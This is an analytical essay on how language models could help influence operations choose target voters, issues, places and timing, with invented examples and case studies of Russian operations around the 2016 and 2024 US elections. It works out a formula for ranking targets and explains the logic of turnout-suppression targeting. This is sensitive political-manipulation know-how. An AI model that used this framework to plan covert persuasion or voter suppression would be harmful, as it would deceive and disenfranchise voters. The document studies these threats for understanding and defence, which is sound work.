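# Language models as planners of influence operations: choosing which voters and issues to target

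## What choosing targets means in an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change political opinions or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against other countries, and politicians run them at home. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended fake personas that posted about Brazilian politics and had links to lawmakers and to President Jair Bolsonaro and his sons. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, count well over a hundred operations that Meta and Twitter had removed since 2016, from dozens of countries. They define such operations by their use of concealment or deception, so the message may be true and the sender may be anyone.

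Much of the early worry about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, concerned the fluent posts they write cheaply. But before an influence operation posts anything, a person or model has to decide whom to reach, on which issue, where and when. This choice is target selection, and whoever makes it is the planner. Some operations hardly select targets at all. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, once posted a blog about European politics on a forum for the civil service in Pakistan. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) calls this way of working "post and pray".

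### Eight decisions

Suppose the operator of an influence operation wants the governing party of a small fictional country to lose its majority in the national assembly. The operator has about eight decisions to make.

| Decision | The invented operation's answer | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The governing party loses its majority | Sets the standard for a good target |
| Audience | Commuters who voted for the party without enthusiasm | Target selection |
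| Issue | A planned bridge toll | Target selection |
| Place | Tarn, a riverside district | Target selection |
| Moment | The week the council votes on the toll | Target selection |
| Message | A complaint in the voice of a local driver | Content |
| Delivery | A local discussion group online | Some of both |
| Feedback | Movement in local polls | Corrects all the others |

Target selection can be hard to separate from content and delivery. Picking the toll as the issue is target selection, while describing the toll as a tax on nurses is content, but an operator may well decide both at the same time. Delivery overlaps with target selection because each channel has its own audience. For example, anyone who buys an advertisement for one postcode has also chosen a place.

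People who defend against these campaigns divide them in much the same way. *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* describes an open-source framework with four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. DISARM's *P01* sets out the planning phase, which covers strategy, objectives and analysis of the target audience, including its locations, political affiliations and finances. CSET's *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, a 2021 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, likewise starts with reconnaissance of the audience, then moves to accounts and content.

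Nimmo and Hutchins begin their ten-link chain with acquiring accounts and other assets, since an operator usually needs an account before looking around a social network. They leave out strategic goals because they include only what investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence. That rule is sensible for investigators, but it makes planning hard to study. A post might appear in a marginal district because someone chose that district or because someone posted everywhere.

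### The arithmetic of a target

If the goal is to change who wins, a rough formula ranks the possible targets:

value of a target = people reached × treatment effect per person × pivotality ÷ cost

The treatment effect is the change a message causes, measured against similar people who did not receive it. Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected number of votes moved. Pivotality is the chance, per vote, that a small change in votes in one place changes who wins. The multiplication is valid only when the number of votes moved is small compared with the uncertainty about the margin, which is a safe assumption for most operations.

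Here are three invented districts, with costs in an invented currency.

| District | People reached | Net votes moved per 100 reached | Votes moved | Pivotality per vote | Cost in crowns | Chance of changing the result, per 10,000 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwick | 40,000 | 1.0 | 400 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.02% |
| Brannock | 40,000 | 0.4 | 160 | 1 in 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.2% |
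| Tarn | 30,000 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.3% |

Ashwick has the most persuadable voters, and an operator who counted only votes would choose it because more could be moved there than in the other two districts combined. But one party holds Ashwick by such a huge margin that 400 votes make almost no difference. Brannock had the closest race last time, but every ordinary campaign is advertising there too, so attention costs more. Tarn is a little less close but much cheaper, and each crown buys fifteen times as much there as in Ashwick.

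The advantage of finding Tarn is smaller than the last column suggests, though. With 40,000 crowns, an operator who follows the closest-race rule spends everything in Brannock and gets a 0.8% chance of changing the result. A cleverer operator spends 10,000 in Tarn, runs out of people to reach, and spends the other 30,000 in Brannock, for a total chance of 0.9%. That is a gain of one eighth over a rule anybody could apply. These numbers are invented, and others would give a bigger gain or none.

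Researchers have estimated the chance that a single vote decides an American presidential election, in which nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the state's winner. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) multiply the chance that a candidate needs a state to win by the chance that the state's vote is tied if so. Their estimate a week before the 2008 election was about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most, including New Mexico and Virginia. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, by Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), had found a similar figure for close national elections such as 1992, with the probability varying about tenfold among states, and pointed out what this implies for where campaigns should spend.

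These are forecasts, and they change from one election to the next. Just before the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) published a map of the chance that a single vote would decide the outcome. The chance was 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 million in Wisconsin, and close to zero in states such as Maryland and Wyoming. Hillary Clinton then lost Wisconsin by fewer than 23,000 votes. The map was on a public blog, so a foreign planner could have had a respectable state-level estimate of pivotality for free.

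Treatment effects are much harder to obtain. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted voters chosen at random. When a Republican faced a Democrat in a general election, the average effect of contact on vote choice was about zero. Because the formula multiplies the treatment effect by the other terms, a target with zero effect is worthless, however pivotal it is.

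Choosing the audience well can matter a great deal even where average persuasion is nil, because some groups of voters do change their minds. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a short brief on the same research, Kalla and Broockman describe their work with Working America, a labour organisation that canvasses voters. It ran experiments early in the campaign, found groups it could persuade, and sent its canvassers back to people like them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition. In another it produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in a Senate race. The choice of audience depended on experimental data, and these were open conversations with a known organisation, so the numbers can't be assumed to apply to anonymous posts.

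### Three aims, three sets of targets

Which voters an operation targets depends on its goal. A voter who switches sides shifts the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it, while an opponent's supporter who stays at home shifts it by one. An operation that wants to lower turnout therefore has to affect twice as many people for the same result. Instead of undecided voters, it targets the opponent's lukewarm supporters, who would never switch but might not bother to vote.

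The best evidence of this kind of targeting comes from Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*. They recorded the online advertisements that reached 10,441 people in the six weeks before the 2016 US election and matched each person to official turnout records. Advertisements discouraging people from voting, such as "Boycott the Election", went disproportionately to non-white people in majority non-white counties of battleground states. Income and education were not associated with who saw them. The sponsors, which included foreign operations, had filed no reports with the Federal Election Commission. Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio that such groups targeted "weaker links" in the Democratic Party, people who disliked their own candidate or distrusted politicians generally.

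It is less certain whether the advertisements worked. People who saw them turned out at a rate 1.9% lower, but nobody assigned the advertisements at random, and an advertising system that targets disaffected people will reach many who were going to stay at home anyway. The study's larger figure, a gap of 14.2%, compares non-white voters who saw the advertisements in those battleground counties with white voters elsewhere who did not, and these groups differ in many ways besides advertising. The targeting pattern itself is more certain because the researchers measured it directly. It follows simple arithmetic, since votes in a battleground state are more likely to decide the election, and when a group leans heavily to one party, most of the lost votes come from that party.

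An operation that wants to deepen division can drop pivotality from the formula. Ashwick is a waste of money for anyone who wants to change the result, but it becomes a reasonable target for division if two communities there already dislike each other. In 2016, Russian operators arranged a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, although Texas was not a battleground. Division also lacks an agreed unit. A street confrontation, a week of angry coverage and a small rise in mutual dislike can't be added up as votes can, so it is difficult to say that one target for this purpose was better than another.

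### Leverage points that simple rules miss

A leverage point is a group, issue, place or event where a given effort changes the outcome more than it would in most others. Brannock and Tarn are both leverage points, but Brannock is an obvious one. A leverage point is non-obvious if it would be missed by rules that take no effort to apply, which are going to the closest races last time, picking the issue at the top of the national polls, reaching the group with the most undecided voters, and posting in the final week. A model that recommends Pennsylvania for an American presidential election adds nothing to these rules.

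In the invented country, a non-obvious swing issue might be the bridge toll. National polls rank housing first and don't cover tolls, but a third of all workers in Tarn cross the bridge every day, and the governing party's own voters disagree about the charge. Real campaigns have found issues like this. Kalla and Broockman describe an effort in the 2008 Senate race in Oregon, where Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with an organisation that supported abortion rights. They used a survey to identify voters who shared the organisation's position and a mailing to inform them that the sitting senator did not. Some changed their vote. The effort depended on an unusual situation in which many of the senator's supporters disagreed with him on the issue and his opponents could identify them by name.

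A linked event is one whose political meaning depends on something happening elsewhere. Suppose that nine days before the vote, a shipping company in a neighbouring country will announce whether it is closing a ferry route. If it closes the route, all the ferry's traffic will move to the toll bridge. No election calendar lists the announcement, and a planner has to compare a company filing in one language with a council agenda in another to see the connection.

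Corrie, a fourth district, is the susceptible one. It split 61 to 39 last time, so the closest-race rule excludes it. Since then, a commission has redrawn its boundary to include a new town, and its popular member has retired. All of this is public, but it is spread across three places that few people read together.

All three examples are also untested stories. Tarn's commuters may have stopped caring about the toll by election day, and Corrie's new town may vote the same way the old district did. Language models are very good at producing stories like these, so a surprising suggestion is weak evidence by itself. It has to work better than the simple rule with the same messages and budget, and only an experiment can measure the size of that improvement (the targeting uplift).

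### From writing to planning

Forecasts in 2023 of how language models might change influence operations were mostly about writing. Goldstein and colleagues, drawing on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts, listed seven possible changes, none of which involved a model choosing the audience, the issue or the place. Cheaper text would bring in more propagandists, help firms that sell propaganda and let campaigns grow. Existing tactics would cost less, and new ones, such as one-to-one chatbots, would appear. Messages would become more persuasive, and they would be harder to detect because they would contain fewer copied phrases.

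Their calculation of costs shows the emphasis well. It compares people who write posts with people who review a model's drafts, and it finds that once a draft costs almost nothing to generate, the model saves money if

posts reviewed per hour ÷ posts written per hour > 1 ÷ share of drafts fit to use

If one draft in five is usable, reviewing drafts saves time only when a reviewer can get through more than five in the time it takes to write one post. This calculation does not take the posts' audience into account.

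The report comes closest to discussing planning in three places. It suggests that models might tailor articles to a reader's demographics, that operators might test content on one platform before spreading it to others, and that ordinary software might select people with receptive interests and pass their profiles to a model, which would do the writing. This was a fair reading of the technology. The models of 2022 could produce about 1,500 words at a time and had no information about events after their training, so they could hardly have chosen when to act. Goldstein and colleagues also wrote that their projections were "not intended as explicit forecasts", and it would be unfair to fault them for what they left out. The second part of CSET's *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns* had raised targeting in 2021. It predicted that machine learning would "precisely target individuals"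 by finding patterns in large stores of personal data, not by having a language model read the local news.

By 2025 the two ideas had merged. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The paper projects that such agents could map social networks, identify key communities and their beliefs, follow trending topics and position themselves for the greatest effect, which amounts to target selection.

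The most plausible thing a model adds is the ability to read large amounts of text. *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames* (Burghardt, Chen and Lerman, 2024), which was meant to help defenders, gave an early sign of this. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to identify the target country and political goal of 126 past operations. It did much better than simple baselines but still made plenty of mistakes. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers did not have the original posts and GPT-3.5 instead wrote posts from the descriptions, then tried to recover the descriptions from those posts. They also applied their methods to millions of real posts about a French election and a military exercise in the Philippines, using a smaller model to sort posts by issue. All the GPT-3.5 work cost about $50. A planner could use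 the same skill to read council minutes, company filings and local papers from every district in a country and notice when one bears on another, which no small team could do by hand.

A planner can also iterate easily, though this may help less than it seems. It can ask for a hundred candidate districts, have a second model look for flaws in each one, and keep those that hold up. Schroeder and colleagues imagine agents running millions of small A/B tests, in which comparable people see different versions of a post and the agents spread the version that gets the better response. These tests would mostly measure engagement. Goldstein and colleagues had already warned that clicks and shares are inadequate measures of influence, and a system that follows clicks could easily end up targeting Ashwick.

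A model may lack the information that campaigns keep private or pay to create. Parties do not publish their private polls. Ballots are secret, so an operator abroad sees only one set of vote totals after the election, which also reflects every other influence on the vote. Few public sources report the measured effect of a particular message in a particular place. In the invented country, Tarn is the better target if the toll message moves 0.5 votes per 100 people, but Brannock is better if it moves 0.3. An experiment on evenly split voters would need about 500,000 people in each of its two groups to tell those figures apart, and the operator can reach only 30,000 people in Tarn. An experiment with 5,000 people in each group would clearly detect the effect of a doorstep conversation that moves five votes in 100, which is why Working America could learn where to canvass. A planner working with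 posts would have to rely on estimates from experiments done elsewhere, which average about zero in general elections.

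## The Russian operations around the 2016 US election

The Russian effort around the 2016 US election is one of the best-documented examples of how the operators of an influence operation picked their targets. It had two parts. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran fake American accounts and pages on social media. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, stole emails from leading Democrats, and the website WikiLeaks published them.

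The evidence on the IRA's choices comes mainly from the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the indictment that special counsel Robert Mueller obtained in February 2018, and from the second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. Mueller's 2019 report and the Senate committee's fifth volume, from 2020, cover the emails and the Trump campaign in more detail. The indictment is unusually useful because it quotes the operators' own messages, but it is a prosecutor's account and its claims were never tested at trial.

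### How the agency studied Americans

The IRA had an American department by April 2014. By May its stated goal was to spread "distrust towards the candidates and the political system in general". That June two employees, Anna Bogacheva and Aleksandra Krylova, spent three weeks in the United States, stopping in Nevada, California, New Mexico, Colorado, Illinois, Michigan, Louisiana, Texas and New York. Four people had applied for visas, pretending that the trip was personal, but only Bogacheva and Krylova got them. A colleague spent a few days in Atlanta in November.

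Krylova exchanged an intelligence report on the trip with the agency's second-in-command, but the indictment does not describe its contents. The itinerary mixed contested states such as Nevada and Colorado with California and New York, where the result was never in doubt, so the stops don't seem to have been chosen for their electoral importance. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought the visit probably helped the agency refine its tactics, but regarded it as a small part of the research.

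Staff did most of the research at desks, tracking American political groups online and recording how many members each one had, how often it posted and how many comments a typical post drew. A former employee told the Russian broadcaster Dozhd that staff also had to study tens of thousands of comments to learn how Americans argued. Later the agency applied the same measures to its own pages. These measures are a decent way to find subjects that people are already angry about. They can't identify people who might change their vote, or places where their votes would matter, because a furious comment from a safe state counts as much as one from a close state.

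### The groups the agency addressed

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the Internet Research Agency (IRA) targeted no group of Americans more than Black Americans. Over 66% of the IRA's Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and 96% of its YouTube content concerned race or police brutality. Five of its ten biggest Instagram accounts addressed Black audiences. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, an analysis the committee requested, found that the agency aimed one or two pages or accounts at each of the other ethnic and religious groups it targeted, and dozens at Black Americans. The agency also tried to recruit people, and paid one Black activist about $700 to teach twelve self-defence classes in a park.

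Someone may have worked out that targeting Black voters could have an outsized effect on the 2016 election, but exploiting race was also an old practice. The committee notes that before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent African and Asian Olympic committees letters it had forged in the name of the Ku Klux Klan. An organisation that wanted to divide Americans, and measured its success in comments, would have chosen race without analysing the election.

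The agency also ran many conservative pages. "Stop A.I.", which was about illegal immigration, drew nearly 12.5 million likes, shares and comments, slightly more than "Blacktivist", the agency's best-known page for Black readers. Managers told all these pages to take the same line on the candidates. In February 2016 they told staff to criticise Hillary Clinton and everyone else except Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and in September they reprimanded the person running an anti-immigration page for not attacking Clinton often enough.

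In the second half of 2016 the agency began using its minority audiences for electoral purposes. In October its Instagram account "Woke Blacks" argued that Black people would be better off not voting, and five days before the election "Blacktivist" bought an advertisement recommending Jill Stein of the Green Party. A page for Muslims announced a boycott of the election. Young Mie Kim analysed the agency's Facebook advertisements and found no comparable effort to keep conservatives at home. This part of the operation did make electoral sense, because the agency was asking a heavily Democratic group for something easier than a vote for Trump. But it came late, and it used audiences the agency had built for other reasons.

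### Where the advertisements went

Advertisements are the best evidence of which places the IRA targeted, because a buyer has to specify a location. The IRA bought 3,393 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for about $100,000 over two years. These were a small part of its work. By September 2016 its parent project was spending about $1.25 million a month, though some of that paid for operations in Russia and other countries. The IRA aimed only about a quarter of the advertisements at particular states, cities or universities. Of the 1,519 that people saw before the election, 77 mentioned Clinton or Trump.

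At a hearing in November 2017, the committee's chairman, Richard Burr, gave figures suggesting that the Russians had not focused on the closest states. As Gizmodo reported, the agency aimed 262 advertisements at Maryland, which Clinton won by 26 points, and 55 at Wisconsin, which Trump won by less than one point. The three most heavily targeted states were New York, Missouri and Maryland. Ferguson in Missouri and Baltimore in Maryland were big targets, and both had seen large protests after a Black man died at the hands of the police. CNN (2017) had listed Wisconsin and Michigan, which Trump also won by less than a point, among the targeted states. This encouraged the idea that the Russians had known where to aim, but the list also included Alabama, California and New York.

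The Russian operations spent very little on advertisements in the decisive states. Hot Air (2018) repeats Burr's totals of $1,979 for Wisconsin, $823 for Michigan and $300 for Pennsylvania. Nearly all the Wisconsin advertisements ran before the primary, according to The Washington Times (2017), and none of them named Trump. The advertisements in Michigan and Wisconsin were overwhelmingly about police brutality.

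The agency picked places in swing states about as often as an operator who ignored the electoral map would have. Of its 1,673 location choices, 543, or 32%, were in swing states, and roughly 30% of Americans lived in the dozen or so states usually listed as swing states. The Oxford researchers who counted these choices for the committee thought that race explained them better than the Electoral College did. The agency mostly picked cities with large, well-established Black communities and places where the Black Lives Matter movement had flared up.

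Some evidence suggests that the Russian operation did target battleground states. Roll Call's *A Deeper Look at 2016 Facebook Ads Targeting Pennsylvania, Wisconsin* (2018) describes a study of 5 million paid Facebook advertisements that reached nearly 10,000 people in the last six weeks of the campaign. The researchers concluded that divisive campaigns "clearly targeted battleground states", including Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. However, investigators had linked only one in six of the suspicious groups to Russia. The finding covers all the groups together, so it could be true even if the Russian ones hardly targeted battleground states.

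The IRA's methods were also basic: it selected broad places and interests, and never uploaded lists of named people to reach, though Facebook let advertisers do so. This was far cruder than the personality targeting that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was selling at the time.

The IRA wanted both to elect Trump and to set Americans against each other, and it spent most of its advertising budget on the second goal. Baltimore was a sensible target for that goal. Advertising there could not help elect Trump, because in Maryland, as in the invented district of Ashwick, moving votes could not change the result.

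### The advice about purple states

In June 2016, more than two years after the agency formed its American department, operators posing as Americans talked online with a real activist from a Texas grassroots group, who told them to concentrate on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida", states that either party might win. According to the Justice Department, the operators then commonly referred to targeting "purple states" when directing their work. WILL's *The Russia Investigations* remarks that this advice might seem obvious to Americans.

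The operators acted on it. They organised rallies called "Florida Goes Trump" for 20 August and claimed thirteen confirmed locations. The day before, they wrote to the Texan that the rallies came from thinking about the recommendation. Their Facebook advertisements for the rallies reached over 59,000 people in Florida, of whom about 8,300 clicked. At least three cities had rallies, and the operators paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in prison uniform. In the autumn they advertised "Miners for Trump" rallies in Pennsylvania. This was about as close as the IRA came to matching an issue and an audience to a state that decided the election. They also kept holding rallies in New York, where no forecaster expected a close race.

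Had a current chatbot been available in 2014, it could have given the same advice then, in a few seconds. That would have saved some time, but simple rules already identify the closest states. With web access, the chatbot would also have produced a better list. Clinton carried Colorado and Virginia, while Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania decided the election. The IRA could have chosen better targets without foreseeing that upset. A model that read Andrew Gelman's pre-election map would have recommended about a dozen states, including Wisconsin but not Maryland.

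When the operators asked for help publicising the Florida rallies, the Texan activist agreed to pass the details on to contacts. Local Trump supporters elsewhere suggested sites and volunteered as coordinators. A chatbot can't vouch for a stranger to Florida's Tea Party groups as an activist can, though it can describe those groups.

The agency may not have lacked advice. Its employees knew from June 2016 to focus on swing states, yet its advertising in Pennsylvania came to only $300 in total. The advice changed where the agency held some rallies, but there is little sign that it changed much else. Russian planners preparing for the 2024 election included swing states in their proposals from the start.

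The advertising records suggest that the Russian operators could have chosen their targets much better in 2016. The popular account gives them more credit. In *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries influence U.S. elections*, Tuquero (2023) writes that the interference targeted key groups of voters and swing states, and quotes experts who expected AI mainly to make content cheaper. One thought that a few people might soon do the work of 40. Cheaper content would have been the main concern if the 2016 operators had already known how to choose their targets.

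### The polling data

The Russians may have had much better information than an activist's tip. Paul Manafort, who chaired Trump's campaign until August 2016, had its internal polling data passed to Konstantin Kilimnik, a business associate from his years as a consultant in Ukraine. The two also met in New York that August to talk about strategy. Manafort's deputy, Rick Gates, told Mueller's investigators that they discussed the battleground states, which Manafort identified as Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Minnesota. This list was far better than the Texan's, since Trump won three of the four states and narrowly lost the other.

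PBS reported that Mueller did not conclude what Kilimnik did with the data. The Senate committee's fifth volume went further than Mueller and called Kilimnik a Russian intelligence officer. But the committee was "unable to reliably determine" why Manafort shared the data or with whom Kilimnik shared it, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate report*. Manafort's motive may have been commercial, since he told Gates that working for the campaign would be good for business, and he hoped to recover money he believed others owed him.

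Readers of the fifth volume disagreed about how much it established. In additional views published by the Senate Intelligence Committee, its Democratic members stressed that the campaign's chairman had repeatedly given polling data to Kilimnik, whom they described as a Russian intelligence officer. RealClearInvestigations (2020) objected that the report gave no concrete evidence for its conclusions about Kilimnik. WHYY's *Senate Intelligence Committee report* notes that the committee also cited "some evidence" of a connection between Kilimnik and the leaked emails. In April 2021 the US Treasury stated that Kilimnik had given Russian intelligence sensitive information on polling and strategy. It published no evidence and did not say what Russian intelligence did with the information.

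The campaign's polls would have helped a planner judge which states were close and which groups were wavering. On the available evidence, they were the best targeting information that reached any Russian in 2016, but there is no sign that the IRA used them to target its advertisements. Nearly all the Wisconsin advertisements ran before the state's April primary, months before the New York meeting, and the agency spent very little in Michigan and Pennsylvania. Someone may have used the data in a way that left no public trace.

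### The timing of the emails

The leaks show more deliberate planning, at least in their timing. WikiLeaks released about 20,000 emails from the Democratic National Committee on 22 July 2016, three days before the party's convention. Some of them showed party officials disparaging Sanders, and the party's chair announced her resignation within two days. Earlier that month WikiLeaks had asked an online persona run by the GRU for anything it had on Clinton. In the message, which Mueller's report quotes, WikiLeaks explained that the convention was approaching and that Clinton would win over Sanders's supporters after it. This reasoning about which voters to target, which grievance to use and when to act came from WikiLeaks, and the GRU supplied the documents.

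The second release was on 7 October. That afternoon *The Washington Post* published a recording of Trump boasting about grabbing women, and within an hour WikiLeaks began to post the emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. This looks like an attempt to bury the recording, but it could also be a coincidence, because WikiLeaks had said three days earlier that it would publish new material every week. Investigators never established who chose the time of the release, or why.

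On 6 October the IRA's accounts sent nearly 18,000 tweets, at about a dozen a minute, and accounts posing as left-wing Americans were especially active that day and the next. Researchers at Clemson University suspected that the agency was preparing Sanders's supporters for the Podesta emails, but the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that nobody had established a clear connection. The agency usually reacted to events. Its activity rose around the candidates' debates, and when Clinton fell ill at a ceremony on 11 September, its accounts joined others in posting hashtags about her health.

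In her 2018 book *Cyberwar*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, made the best-known case that the Russian operations probably helped Trump to win. She attributed much of their effect to the leaked emails, which gave reporters a steady supply of stories about Clinton in the last month of the campaign. Those stories competed for attention with the *Access Hollywood* recording of Trump. The leaks also came up in the debates. On 9 October a moderator asked Clinton about a leaked speech in which she had said that politicians need a public and a private position, and ten days later another moderator quoted her on open borders. Jamieson found in survey data that people who watched those debates came away thinking Clinton less straightforward, while people who had not watched showed no such change. She also noted that the groups addressed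 by the Internet Research Agency's accounts overlapped with those Trump needed to mobilise or wanted to stay at home. Because about 78,000 votes decided three states, she thought a small effect would have been enough.

The argument has some weaknesses. People who choose to watch a debate differ from those who don't, and a debate contains much besides one question about a speech. Clinton's lead in the national polls also grew in the ten days after 7 October, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect from the emails, although it might have grown more without them. Only 78,000 votes decided the election, so almost anything that happened could have changed the result, including the FBI director's letter about Clinton's emails eleven days before the vote. The claim that the trolls' audiences overlapped with Trump's needs concerns whom the agency addressed and does not show that anyone changed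 their mind. The Justice Department pointed out that the indictment did not allege any change in the outcome, and Jamieson herself called her conclusion probable, not proven. I think the leaks are the stronger half of her case, because they reached voters through ordinary news, which far more people saw.

### What the Twitter study found

The most careful test of whether the Russian posts changed people's views is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and checked them against Twitter's list of Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts. This let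 them compare the change in each person's views with the number of IRA posts in that person's feed, though they could not tell which of those posts anyone had read.

Eady and colleagues estimate from their sample that at least 32 million Americans had a Russian post in their feeds. But 1% of users received 70% of the exposure, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median user had none. People who called themselves strong Republicans got about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

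Exposure to the Russian Twitter posts had no meaningful relationship with changes in people's views on eight issues, in how far apart they placed the candidates, or in their votes. The best estimate is that exposure moved votes 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a plausible range from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. If 0.78% of users switched from Clinton to Trump, the top of that range, the margin among users would move by about 1.6 points. About a fifth of adults were on Twitter, so the margin across the electorate would move by roughly a third of a point. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Clinton needed all three of Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania to win. The Twitter campaign alone is therefore very unlikely to have decided the election.

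The finding on attitudes is weaker than it sounds. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations for nearly all the measures, but they cite a large experiment in which real issue advertising moved opinions by about 0.01. Their study would have missed an effect of ordinary size. Much of the information also comes from a handful of heavily exposed respondents, most of them presumably Republicans, since 1% of the sample is 15 people. The researchers also did not assign exposure at random.

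The study also provides little evidence about Black Americans, the IRA's main audience. A sample this size that mirrored the adult population would include fewer than 200 Black respondents, and the agency's largest Black audiences were on Instagram and Facebook. Instagram users liked or commented on the agency's posts 187 million times, compared with 76 million interactions on Facebook and 72 million on Twitter. The analysis finds no link between exposure and abstaining or voting for a third party, but most of the exposure went to people the anti-voting posts were not meant for. Eady and colleagues say their results don't cover other platforms or the hacked emails. They add that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

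### Targets, messages or reach

Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people came across the material over two years, so a small audience can't explain the results. But most of these people saw very little of it among everything else in their feeds.

The targeting was poorly suited to electing Trump, partly for reasons outside the planners' control. By election day, 75–80% of the exposure on Twitter came through retweets by ordinary users, who spread the posts largely to committed Republicans. A better planner could have chosen a better audience but could not have kept the posts within it.

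The benefit of better targeting depends on how well the messages worked. To reverse the result in the three decisive states, about 39,000 people would have had to vote differently. Eady and colleagues suggest an upper limit of 0.7 votes switched per 100 people exposed, based on studies of legitimate campaign advertising. At that rate, the IRA would have needed to reach 5.6 million people in those states. Its advertisements alone reached 11.4 million people across the country, some of them after the election, so poor targeting would have been a serious mistake if the messages worked that well. At 0.1 votes per 100, the agency would have needed to reach 39 million people in three states where 14 million voted. The lower rate is more realistic, because experiments on campaign contact in general elections have found an average effect near zero.

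Weak messages therefore explain the lack of a measurable effect on votes better than bad targets do. The messages were weak more because presidential votes are hard for anyone to change than because the operators wrote clumsy English. The anti-voting posts may be an exception, since staying home is easier than switching sides, but nobody has measured their effect. The agency's targeting did suit its aim of causing division. It spent $200 promoting the two rival protests in Houston, which ended in a confrontation that local news covered live.

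## Russian plans for American audiences, 2022 to 2026

By the 2024 US election, Russia's Presidential Administration was using contractors to do much of the work that the Internet Research Agency had done in 2016. In September 2024 the American government seized 32 domains used by one of these operations, known as Doppelganger. It copied the websites of real news outlets, such as *The Washington Post* and Fox News, and filled the copies with false articles, some under real journalists' names. It drew readers to them through fake social media accounts and paid advertisements. The FBI attached some of the contractors' planning documents to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024). These documents show what the planners intended, which investigators of the 2016 operation mostly had to infer from advertising records.

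The documents come from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations company founded by Ilya Gambashidze. He took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. Sergei Kiriyenko, President Vladimir Putin's first deputy chief of staff, supervised the work. In July 2022 Kiriyenko backed away from a plan to cover five countries, calling it "an impossible task", and the group settled on Germany, on the rough reasoning that Germans were "more dependent" than the French.

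### The American projects

In the autumn of 2023, the agency began planning for the presidential election under the name "The Good Old U.S.A. Project". It wanted more Americans to think that their government should deal with problems at home instead of wasting money on Ukraine. Donald Trump's supporters already tended to hold this view, and the agency wanted it to win. *The Doppelgänger Dossier* (2024), from the national security blog emptywheel, notes that the plan aimed to raise opposition to supporting Ukraine from 41% to 51%.

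The agency's long list of audiences included six swing states, which The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns* identifies as Nevada, Georgia, Arizona, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. The agency also wanted to reach Hispanic Americans, American Jews, gamers, and users of Reddit and 4chan. It considered the gamers and the Reddit and 4chan users the backbone of right-wing trends in the United States. Another entry, quoted in Axios' *Russia backed widespread election interference scheme, DOJ says* (2024), covered residents of "conservative states" who more often vote Republican. Its examples included Texas, Alabama, Kansas, Wyoming and Louisiana.

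Other proposals used different audiences and very different measures of progress.

| Project | Audience and places | Targets the agency set |
|---|---|---|
| Good Old U.S.A. | Six swing states, conservative states, Hispanic Americans, American Jews, gamers | Opposition to supporting Ukraine up from 41% to 51% |
| Guerrilla Media Campaign | Republican voters, Trump supporters, believers in "traditional family values", white lower-middle and middle-class Americans | 8–10 posts and 40–60 comments, plus 3–4 pictures, videos and memes a day |
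| Social Media Influencers Network | Readers of 200 fake Twitter accounts, four for each state | 1 million subscribers within a year |
| Information outreach in Israel | Israelis and, through them, American Jews | More Israelis supporting Russia; 20 posts and 300 comments a day |

The agency also proposed stirring up anti-American feeling in Mexico under the slogan "México no perdona" ("Mexico does not forgive"). It reasoned that a confrontation with Mexico would shift the American debate towards the border, which Trump had campaigned on for years.

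### How obvious the choices were

The agency's list of swing states was sound, and much better than the Texan activist's tip in 2016, but anyone could have compiled it by picking the closest states in the 2020 election. All six states on the list were among the seven closest, and the agency left out only North Carolina.

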